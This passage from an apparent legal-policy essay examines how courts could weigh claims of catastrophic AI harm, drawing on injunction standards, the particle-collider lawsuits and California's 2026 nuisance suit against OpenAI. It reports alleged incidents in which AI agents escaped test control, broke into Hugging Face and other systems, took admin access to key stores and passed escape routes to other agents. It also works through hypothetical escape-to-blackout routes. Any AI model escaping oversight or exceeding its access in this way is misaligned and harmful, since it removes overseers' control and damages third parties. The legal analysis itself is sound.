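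Evidence of danger would not be enough for an agency that tried to license frontier AI training under an older statute on consumer products or trade. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding who may train frontier AI would almost certainly be such a power, so a court could strike down the rule on that ground without looking at the evidence.

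## Deciding whether to order a halt or other safeguards

No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so people who want to stop a company from developing them have asked judges to order a halt. The judge would do this through an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. A permanent injunction follows a win at trial. Plaintiffs who think they cannot wait that long can ask for a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case is over. The judge must then rule on that request before either side has presented its full evidence.

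### Why "likely" harm is hard to show

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court set out what a plaintiff must show to get a preliminary injunction from a federal court:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not make good.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides favours the order.
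4. The order is in the public interest.

Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council concerned Navy sonar exercises off southern California, which environmental groups said were injuring whales. The Navy had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal, but its own assessment predicted hundreds of injuries. The Ninth Circuit had held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm could be enough if the groups had a strong legal case. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too lenient and that the harm must be likely. It did not resolve the dispute over the whales, because it found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any injury to them. AI developers with the government's support could cite that part of the ruling to argue that a halt would endanger national security.

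Human extinction would be irreparable, but that does not make it likely. A firm with a 60 percent chance of an unrecoverable $1 million loss would probably meet *Winter*'s second requirement, that irreparable harm be likely, but someone facing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people probably would not. The requirement is even harder to meet because a preliminary order covers only the period before trial. If the 1 in 1,000 risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of disaster in the 18 months before a trial is only about 1 in 6,700.

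A plaintiff can sometimes avoid this problem by pointing to an earlier event that is likely and irreversible, such as the release of a model that anyone can download. The judge would still have to accept that losing the chance to prevent a disaster is itself a harm.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, wrote that courts had sometimes granted orders on a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and she did not think the majority had ended the practice. The Ninth Circuit has since kept some flexibility about how likely the plaintiff must be to win. A plaintiff there who raises serious legal questions may get an order if the hardships tip sharply in its favour, but it must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

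California's courts, where the state and the four nonprofits have sued, use a looser test. The judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side is likely to suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. Very severe harm can therefore make up for a doubtful legal case. It's less clear that severity can make up for a low probability of harm, because the judge still compares harms that are "likely".

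Private plaintiffs who obtain a preliminary injunction must also normally post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Freezing development at five of the largest AI companies could cost billions of dollars, far more than four nonprofits could cover. California's attorney general does not have to post security.

### The collider cases

Opponents of two particle colliders went to court to prevent the destruction of the Earth, but none had obtained a decision on the merits by early 2010 (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*).

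Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, first tried to stop the collider at Brookhaven in New York. He feared it would create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert the planet into an ultra-dense form of matter. A committee of physicists found no danger, partly because nobody had observed stable matter of this kind. Wagner sued anyway, in California and then in New York, and later joined Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, in a suit over CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

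The table lists the main cases and why each one failed.

| Case | Why it failed | Did the court examine the physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Wagner's California suit over Brookhaven | The court had no jurisdiction over what happened at a laboratory in New York | No |
| Wagner's New York suit over Brookhaven (2000) | He was already pursuing the California case | No |
| *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, Hawaii (2008) | The US role in CERN's collider was not a "major federal action" under NEPA | No |
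| The appeal in *Sancho*, Ninth Circuit (2010) | Wagner lacked standing | No |
| Swiss suit against CERN | Treaties give CERN immunity from legal process | No |
| Complaint to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2010) | The complainant gave no coherent account of how the disaster could happen | Only to see whether she had described a possible danger |
| Application to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (2008) | The court refused an emergency order | No |

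In Hawaii, Wagner and Sancho relied on NEPA and on Europe's precautionary principle. The United States had contributed about $531 million, less than a tenth of the collider's construction cost. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Cuniberti, 2008) explains that Judge Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding whether the plaintiffs had standing. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. It added that the United States was only an observer on CERN's council, so the feared destruction of the Earth was "in no way attributable" to the lack of a U.S. environmental impact statement. The collider had already been colliding protons at record energies for months when the court ruled.

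In Strasbourg, a spokeswoman confirmed that the court had rejected the emergency request but would let the applicants continue their case, according to a report that one of Cuniberti's readers quoted. She gave no reason in that statement. Continuing the case could not protect the applicants if the machine destroyed the planet when it started.

The German ruling is the most useful of these for AI because it is the only one in the table decided on the quality of the claim. A German citizen wanted her government to use its influence in CERN to stop the experiments. The judges held that general distrust of physics was not enough, and that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. They reasoned that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. In 2012 an administrative appeals court in Münster also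 rejected her claim, citing CERN's safety reviews.

A court that had examined the physics would have found a fairly accessible argument. For billions of years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the collider can produce. The main complication is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might stay. Cartlidge explains that physicists answered this by pointing to white dwarfs, which are dense enough to trap such black holes and yet still exist. AI developers have no comparable evidence, because frontier models do not occur in nature.

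AI companies also lack most of the defences that ended the collider cases. Several of the largest are based in California, none has treaty immunity, and a plaintiff suing under state law does not have to show that there was a major federal action. A court is therefore more likely to have to examine the evidence in an AI case.

### Johnson's three breakdowns and the arithmetic of infinite loss

Eric Johnson wanted courts to be ready for cases in which the alleged harm is the end of the world. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argued that three parts of the law stop working in such cases.

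The first legal framework is the law of preliminary injunctions. If a judge wrongly refuses the order, everyone dies, whereas wrongly granting it stops a major scientific project for nothing. This difference in hardship is so large that it could override the other factors in the test, but a judge who focuses on likelihood will almost always refuse the order.

Expert testimony is the second problem. Johnson points out that in a case about black hole risk, every possible witness has a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in survival. Judges normally deal with biased experts by finding neutral ones, but in such a case there may not be any, and the same is partly true of AI.

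Cost-benefit analysis, the third, breaks down for a mathematical reason. An order is worth its cost if

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss from the disaster > cost of the order

Suppose a halt to AI development would cost $1 trillion and a court values each life at $10 million. The table gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the halt.

| Loss the court counts | Value of the loss | Reduction in risk needed |
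|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | $100 trillion | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone alive, about 8 billion people | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 80,000 |
| 1,000 times as many people, to include future generations | $80 quintillion | 1 in 80 million |
| An infinite loss | Infinite | Anything above zero |

In the last row, the plaintiff wins even though the probability of catastrophe is only 1 in 10^40. Evidence can't change the result, because nobody can prove that a risk is exactly zero. The defendant can reply that a halt has a 1 in 10^50 chance of dooming humanity. Halting and not halting then both have an infinite expected loss, so the formula gives no answer.

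Capping the loss doesn't solve the legal problem, because the probability threshold still falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 80 million as the court counts more people. Expert evidence on AI is much too weak to show where in that range a risk lies.

Automatically refusing to order safeguards is no better. If "likely" means more likely than not, a judge would have to refuse an order even if the chance of extinction were 49 percent, a result few people would defend.

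Johnson wanted judges to decide such cases by using the method described earlier to examine the people and institutions behind the safety assessment. He accepted that "frivolous objectors" could exploit courts that always chose caution. Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on a CERN experiment, told Cartlidge that he would hate to see a scientific project's fate depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". John Ellis of CERN could not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. They have a point, but a judge asked for an emergency order has to grant or deny it, and refusing to look at the evidence also has consequences.

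### Wilsonville and the threat of a nuisance

Long before the collider lawsuits, courts had halted dangerous activities to prevent disasters. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to close its chemical-waste landfill and remove the waste already buried there, although state regulators had licensed the site and no disaster had happened. The landfill held highly toxic waste, including PCBs, in trenches above an abandoned coal mine.

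During the 104-day trial, the village's experts testified that the ground could sink into the old mine and crack the trenches, the trenches could fill with water and overflow, and chemicals could react and explode. The company's experts thought the site was safe. The court treated the landfill as a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as clean air or water. It held that judges may prohibit a future nuisance if it is "highly probable", and that this one was.

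The result supports early action, but the standard would not help someone who can prove only a 1 in 1,000 risk. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but wanted to replace the standard with a sliding scale of probability and severity, like the one in *Ethyl*. He warned that under the majority's rule, someone could continue an extremely dangerous activity until they had "driven an entire community to the brink of certain disaster".

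The Illinois State Geological Survey later found that chemicals at the site had moved through the ground much faster than expected. This supports one of the village experts' predictions, but it doesn't show that an explosion was ever likely.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, came closer to Ryan's view in *Michigan v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011). Five states wanted a preliminary injunction to keep invasive Asian carp out of the Great Lakes, partly by closing locks near Chicago. The court found a "non-trivial chance" that the fish would invade in harmful numbers, and treated this as a sufficient likelihood of harm at that stage. It still refused the injunction because government agencies were already making a large effort to stop the carp and had promised more.

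Ryan's scale would let judges consider how severe a disaster would be, and the German requirement of a coherent account would stop a plaintiff from winning just by describing a worse disaster. Under both rules, a plaintiff in an AI case would have to produce evidence that the system can take each step towards the harm, but could then succeed with a lower probability if the harm were very large. The judge would also ask how much the order would reduce the risk. If rivals outside the court's reach would build the same system a few months later, halting one company might remove only a tenth of the risk.

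The scale still doesn't set a minimum probability of harm for issuing an order. A judge can limit the damage from a mistake by making the order less severe when the evidence is weaker.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on grounds that do not require a forecast of catastrophe. His complaint of November 16, 2026, runs to 31 pages, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous agents without adequate safeguards, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about that testing.

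The California Attorney General begins with the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections while training and testing its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

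Other incidents support the allegation of a pattern. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists several from the complaint:

- Agents attacked or misused RubyGems (a library of software components), the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.
- They took data from Australian government websites.
- They gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys.
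- OpenAI warned dozens of other organisations that agents had entered their systems, and some of these agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

The state wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would be only $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, but courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

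OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company takes such behaviour seriously and would keep working with the attorney general on industry safety standards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also helps the state, because a problem that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

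The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on November 22. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI in court.

### Why the state argues from past failures

The California Attorney General's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to Barmann, it also raises the danger of AI agents interfering with power grids and hospitals. But the state contrasts its case with "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the July attack a foreseeable result of OpenAI's own decisions.

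This approach makes the case much easier to prove. The state can use the company's records and admissions to establish what happened, so it doesn't need an expert on extinction. Frequent past incidents are also evidence that more are likely. If losses of control happened at random, on average once every six months, the chance of at least one in the next year would be about 86 percent. A judge can find that another loss of control is likely without knowing the chance of mass death.

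To win its deception claim, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but it does not have to show that anyone relied on them or lost money. This may be the state's easiest claim, since it depends on comparing what OpenAI told people with what it did. But the natural remedy is an order to stop making the misleading statements. To restrict how OpenAI tests its models, the state will probably need to win its nuisance claim or show that the testing itself was unlawful or unfair.

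California law defines a public nuisance broadly, as something that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the state must connect it to OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI could answer that its agents harmed a few dozen organisations rather than the public, and that each organisation can sue for its own losses. The state's best reply is that many people depend on shared software libraries and government databases.

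The closest California precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). An appeals court held that companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, and that they had to pay to deal with the paint before it poisoned more children. The state's evidence that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous would similarly help establish a public nuisance.

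The criticism that public nuisance lets judges regulate whole industries without a statute applies less well to the July attack than to opioid sales. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly for this reason. But Johnson & Johnson sold a lawful product that other people prescribed and misused, while OpenAI was running the agents itself when they broke into somebody else's computers. OpenAI's case is closer to the traditional nuisance of keeping something dangerous that escapes onto a neighbour's land.

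If the state asks for a preliminary injunction, it will have an advantage over private plaintiffs. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government body enforces a law that expressly allows injunctions, and will probably win, judges presume that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. The presumption disappears if the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm from the order. OpenAI could probably show this for a total halt, but would find it harder to show for an order to disconnect its test systems from the internet.

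OpenAI could also argue that it has already fixed the problem. An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, so the state must show that they are likely to continue. A company's promise to comply does not settle the question, especially when the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

### Two requests for a halt

Florida and the four nonprofits have asked for more than the safe testing that California emphasises.

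| Plaintiff | What it wants | Main evidence | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Abatement of the nuisance, an injunction, penalties and surrendered profits | Past losses of control and misleading statements | That the incidents harm the public as a whole and will continue |
| Florida | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards | Alleged harms from ChatGPT and weak internal controls | That new models will probably cause serious harm before trial |
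| Four nonprofits | No new frontier models from five companies | Past attacks, and executives' own warnings | That a complete freeze is necessary |

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Florida then asked the state court for a temporary order halting development of new OpenAI models until more safety measures were in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). It also wanted to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

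The judge had not ruled by mid-November, but the request may already have had an effect. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The pause weakens Florida's claim that it needs an urgent order, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a short, conditional pause would be ruinous.

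The nonprofits seek an order against all five companies. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that it would cover both developing and deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits call five practices unlawful: letting AI improve itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. A judge could accept the claim about hacking and reject the one about general intelligence. Proving the hacking claim would support an order against releasing models that hack, but not a freeze on developing or deploying other models.

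An order covering five companies addresses OpenAI's complaint about being singled out and reduces the risk that a rival takes over. Companies that slow down together without an order can be sued for doing so. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

Developers will probably argue that such decisions belong to elected officials. OpenAI made this argument against an earlier plaintiff in Hawaii, calling the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The argument is fairly strong when a judge is asked to decide how fast a whole industry should advance, but weak against an ordinary claim that a company broke into someone's computers or misled its customers, which courts decide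 all the time.

### Orders short of a halt

The Supreme Court prefers the least drastic order that will work. In *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), it overturned a nationwide ban on planting genetically engineered alfalfa, partly because cancelling the government's approval of the crop would have protected the farmers who sued. A court hearing an AI case has several options between doing nothing and ordering a halt.

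| Order | Evidence that would support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: report every loss of control to the state within days | The company hid incidents or described them misleadingly | The company cannot report what it fails to notice |
| Monitoring: an outside expert reads test records and can alert the judge | The company missed incidents or reacted slowly | There may be too many records for anyone to read |
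| Testing conditions: no hacking tests on systems that can reach the internet | Particular safeguards failed | Agents may find a route that nobody thought of |
| Staged permission: larger tests only after smaller ones succeed | Escapes are likely and become more harmful as tests grow | Small tests may not predict large ones |
| Halt: no further training or release | Serious harm is likely enough, and lesser orders would not prevent it | A mistake is very expensive, and rivals may continue |

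The settlement that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002 is a good precedent for expert monitoring. It created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code and staff. A similar committee at an AI company would need access to unreleased models and to transcripts of the company's agents. It would also need its own way to search the transcripts, so that it did not depend on a model under investigation.

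An order has to be specific enough for a company to tell whether it is complying. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to adopt "reasonable" data security, because the order did not define what that meant. An order for OpenAI to test its models "safely" would have the same problem. It would be much easier to enforce an order to run agents with hacking skills only on machines with no physical connection to the internet.

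California procedure gives judges another reason to word these orders carefully. If a company appeals, an order requiring it to do something new is normally suspended until the appeal ends, while an order prohibiting something usually stays in force. An order to install outside monitoring might therefore have no effect for a year or more. An order not to run these tests without outside monitoring is more likely to apply at once, although appeals courts look at what an order does as well as its wording.

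A judge who grants permission in stages could base each stage on test results. If 3,000 independent runs produce no escape, the judge can be 95 percent confident that the escape rate is below 1 in 1,000. But at a rate just below that, a test with 1,200 agents would still produce about one escape on average, and in July agents that had found a way out told the others. The judge might therefore allow 50 agents at first and require an expert to check that they cannot communicate before allowing more.

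CERN's collider shows the limits of proceeding in stages. It restarted in November 2009 with collisions at 2.36 trillion electronvolts but was designed to reach 14 trillion. Safe collisions at the lower energy were weak evidence about a danger that might appear only at the higher one. Similarly, an AI model might behave well only until it becomes capable enough to evade its controls.

All of the lesser orders rely on somebody noticing a failure in time to stop the next one. That is reasonable for cyberattacks of the kind seen so far, which victims have detected and survived, but not if the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. A plaintiff who wants a halt should therefore focus on showing that a particular model could do irreversible damage before anyone detected it. Experts can test much of that claim, and it is more useful to a judge than another estimate of the chance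 of extinction.

A halt can also include terms for ending it. OpenAI reportedly said it would resume training once it had added safeguards, which leaves the company to decide when they are good enough. A judge could order the same pause but let an independent expert test the safeguards. The judge could also hold a hearing every 60 days, where the company could ask to resume and the state would have to justify any further delay.

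## A procedure for judging catastrophic AI claims, with a worked case

No court or agency has a standard procedure for judging claims of catastrophic AI harm, but case law, statutes and risk analysis already contain most of the parts. The seven steps below combine them into a proposed procedure. Nobody has adopted it, and it would suit an agency or a judge sitting alone better than a jury.

### The seven steps

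1. State the legal threshold before looking at the evidence. The decision-maker writes down what the law requires someone to prove, such as a likely harm or a significant risk, and over what period. This matters because the same evidence could satisfy *Ethyl* and fail under the Benzene case. The physicist Adrian Kent, whom Johnson quotes, wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposed a risky experiment. That makes it harder to pick a limit that a favoured project happens to meet.
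2. Require a specified causal route. The claimant describes each event between the AI system and the deaths, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required of the woman who feared CERN's collider. At least one AI developer applies a similar test to itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its rule that a catastrophe is plausible only if the company can identify a causal pathway and define a scenario along it that testers can simulate. A court should not copy the simulation requirement, because a danger that nobody can simulate yet may still be real.
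3. Sort the links in that route. A link is observed if it has happened outside a test, tested if researchers have produced it under conditions that others can repeat, and conjectured if it depends on theory or analogy. Reassuring claims need the same sorting. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the materials an outsider needs to check five types of safety claim, and what developers typically leave out. If a company says its model lacks a dangerous ability but withholds those materials, the decision-maker should treat the claim as conjecture.
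4. Admit expert opinions link by link. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled separately on each of Stuart Russell's four opinions in *Musk v. Altman*. An expert on AI agents may be able to explain how they escape but have no reliable way to estimate how many people a blackout would kill. The judge can exclude the estimate and still hear the explanation.
5. Record the chance that the analysis is wrong, using Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula or a written list of the weakest assumptions. Johnson describes a paper in which three CERN theorists concluded that the Brookhaven collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their calculation showed only a low chance of disaster very early in such a run. It was consistent with a high chance of disaster over the whole period.
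6. Match the strength of the evidence to the cost and reversibility of the remedy. *Chemical Manufacturers* set a low standard for a testing order, and *Monsanto v. Geertson* favoured the least drastic order that would work. A 2024 article by Bommasani and others, quoted by Casper and colleagues, similarly reserves a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy".
7. Set a date for review. An annual review like the one in SB 53 would be too slow for an order about one model, which a newer model may replace within months.

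A conjectured link should limit the remedy but not defeat the claim, since every warning about an unprecedented disaster contains at least one. A route with several conjectured links may justify an order to test them, but it will seldom justify an order to stop building a model. The procedure is therefore more demanding than NEPA's old credible-evidence test, which only determined whether an agency had to analyse a disaster.

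### Neutral experts and technical advisers

Most judges would need help to sort the links. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert who works for neither side, but few judges use it. Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed such an expert, just over half of them only once. Yet 87 percent of the judges who answered a second question thought neutral experts could be helpful in some cases.

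The judges gave practical reasons for not appointing their own experts. They often did not see the need until just before trial, and they had trouble arranging payment when one party was poor. Many also preferred to leave the evidence to the two sides. The survey is old, but Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, still described the practice as "rarely employed" after serving as a neutral economist in a patent case.

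Neutral experts have a great deal of influence when judges do appoint them. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the outcome of the case had been consistent with the expert's advice, and only 2 of 58 said no. In one case, a court-appointed physician examined a large number of workers who blamed their illnesses on their working conditions, and the jury followed the physician's findings on every one. This doesn't show that the experts were wrong, or even that they decided most of the cases. Many of the judges said other evidence had mattered as much or more.

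That influence would be a problem in a dispute about AI and extinction, because experts disagree so sharply that a judge who chose one neutral expert might in effect choose the result. It is much safer to appoint an expert on a single link, such as whether a test environment isolates the agents inside it.

A judge can also appoint an independent panel. The Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts, has published a report on two types of panel that judges used in the litigation over silicone breast implants. On one panel, four scientists took about two years to review the evidence and found that it did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue. A judge asked to delay an AI model for 90 days could not wait that long.

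A technical adviser can start sooner. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), the First Circuit held that judges have an inherent power to consult an adviser who explains the evidence. The adviser does not testify, so the parties may have no chance to question the advice. The judge could reduce this problem by putting the questions and answers in writing and letting both sides comment.

### The science court and standing panels

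In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious institution, which journalists named the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) recounts its history. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to argue each side of a technical dispute before other scientists, who would rule only on the facts. Elected officials would then make the political or moral decision. A presidential task force worked out the details in 1976 and presented them at a public forum that September.

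One critic called the plan "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". Political support fell after the November election. Some people wanted to try the procedure on a dispute over a high-voltage power line in western Minnesota, but the full-scale test never took place. We can therefore learn little from the science court's record about whether it would have worked.

Kantrowitz's separation of facts from values is still useful for AI. Scientists could rule on whether agents can escape a particular test environment, and officials could decide whether a 1 in 10,000 risk of mass death is acceptable. But a panel cannot establish the probability of a catastrophe by hearing arguments, and a single official figure would hide the disagreement behind it. A panel on AI should report on each link separately and publish its dissents.

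Kantrowitz distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. But standing committees have lasted much longer than his proposal. Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards permanent in 1957, and it still reviews reactor applications and publishes its advice. Johnson reports that the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested two teams for colliders, a "blue team" to analyse the danger objectively and a "red team" to try to prove the experiment dangerous. A standing AI panel could work the same way if its red team had access to unreleased models.

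Others want a permanent tribunal. Jurs proposed a federal court for the most complex scientific cases. Thomson Reuters' *Law at the speed of innovation* points to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes between the labour secretary and employers. Judges on a similar AI tribunal would gain experience that ordinary judges lack, but the tribunal would first need a federal AI regulator whose orders it could review.

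### Shifting the burden of proof

Plaintiffs usually bear the burden of proof even when the defendant holds the evidence. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents challenging a school district's plan for their disabled child argued that the district should bear the burden because it knew more. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the statute already gave parents a right to see the records.

Courts are more willing to shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose own wrongdoing explains why evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw it happen. The motel had broken a law that required either a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none. The California Supreme Court reasoned that a lifeguard would have been a witness, so it made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths.

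An AI company that ran dangerous agents without keeping legally required records would be in a similar position. A court could presume that the agents had escaped and make the company prove otherwise. The court should not presume the later steps to catastrophe, because the missing records would not have covered them.

California's Evidence Code has a milder rule that fits more cases. Under it, judges and jurors should distrust weak evidence from a party who could have produced stronger evidence. Suppose a company could test in two weeks whether its AI agents can break into a replica of a hospital network, but offers only an executive's opinion that they can't. The judge would have good reason to discount that opinion. Congress could shift the whole burden to companies by requiring them to make a safety case before release.

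### Sunstein's principle and the risks of precaution

The law professor Cass Sunstein has proposed a "catastrophic harm precautionary principle", under which regulators take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three main reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and regulators may face uncertainty that they cannot express as a probability. His related principle for irreversible harm says that when regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. A short delay before the release of a model that anyone can download is an example.

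The main objection to precautions is that they carry risks of their own. Thomson Reuters mentions that constraining AI too much could slow biomedical advances and weaken national security. Sunstein also warns, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which deals with outcomes that have no known probability, that eliminating the worst case can impose high risks and costs or give up large benefits, including potential "miracles".

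Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the precautionary principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Yet almost everyone accepts some such trade-offs. Few people would ban air travel, for example, even though it helps pandemics spread. Phillips-Robins rejects precautionary principles for extreme risks partly because they are too indeterminate to guide a decision.

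These are strong reasons not to let Sunstein's principle decide a case by itself. It remains a good argument for temporary precautions that impose little burden, as long as the decision-maker examines the lost benefits as carefully as the danger. A company that says its model will cure diseases should also have to describe the steps from release to cure and say which ones anyone has tested.

### An invented case: delaying a model for 90 days

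This case and its probabilities are invented. Congress has let an agency, after weighing the costs, set conditions on the release of any AI model that "will endanger the public". A company is about to release a model whose agents can work for weeks without supervision. The agency is considering a 90-day delay, which would cost $2 billion. During the delay, outside testers would look for ways the agents could escape, and the company would have to fix what the testers found.

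The disaster is a long blackout that kills one million people. The agency's staff divide the path to it into four steps and estimate the probability of each during the model's first year of use, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows what share of the risk the delay would have to remove to be worth $2 billion, at the low and high ends of each range.

| Link | Evidence | Best estimate | Plausible range | Share of risk the delay must remove |
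|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape the company's control | Observed with other models | 60% | 40–80% | 35% to 18% |
| They spread until nobody can shut them down | Tested in sealed networks | 10% | 5–15% | 47% to 16% |
| They disable grid controls in several regions | Conjectured | 10% | 1–20% | Impossible to 12% |
| The blackout lasts long enough to kill a million people | Conjectured | 10% | 2–20% | Impossible to 12% |

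Multiplying the best estimates gives a risk of 6 in 10,000, or 600 expected deaths. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values each death prevented at $14.2 million, so the expected loss is $8.52 billion. The delay is worth its cost if

share of the risk removed × $8.52 billion > $2 billion

The delay therefore has to remove more than about 23.5 percent of the risk. Under *Winter*, a federal judge would probably refuse a preliminary injunction on the same evidence.

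Whether the delay would remove that much risk depends on what happens during it. If the company waited 90 days and released the same model, nearly all of the risk would remain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) supports this point with a mathematical model of a pause in AI development. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start reduces the total hazard more than twice as much if developers move their research computing into safety work. Pauses that begin about 16 months later increase the total hazard, because people are by then using a dangerous AI model and little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent. These results depend on the mathematical model's assumptions and concern a much longer period than 90 days, but they are a good reason to attach conditions to any delay.

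If the probability of the disaster is ten times lower, the expected loss is $852 million. The delay would then cost more than it could save, even if it removed the entire risk. The delay breaks even at a probability of about 1.4 in 10,000 if it removes all the risk, and about 2.8 in 10,000 if it removes half.

The agency should therefore investigate the links that could move the risk across that threshold. More evidence about escapes would be the easiest to find but would help very little, because a delay that halved the risk would be worth its cost even at the low end of the range for escapes. A new estimate for either of the two conjectured links could reverse the decision, and the one about grid controls is easier to test. If its probability is 1 percent instead of 10, the whole risk is one-tenth as large.

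For perhaps a few million dollars, testers could let the agents attack a replica of the grid's control systems. If 150 independent attempts all failed, the testers could be 95 percent confident that the success rate was below about 2 percent. The delay would then no longer be worth its cost, provided the replica was at least as easy to attack as the real grid. If the agents often succeeded, the agency would have much stronger grounds for the delay, and the grid's operators would know what to repair. Ordering this test requires less evidence than ordering the delay, so the agency should order the test first if there is time before the release.

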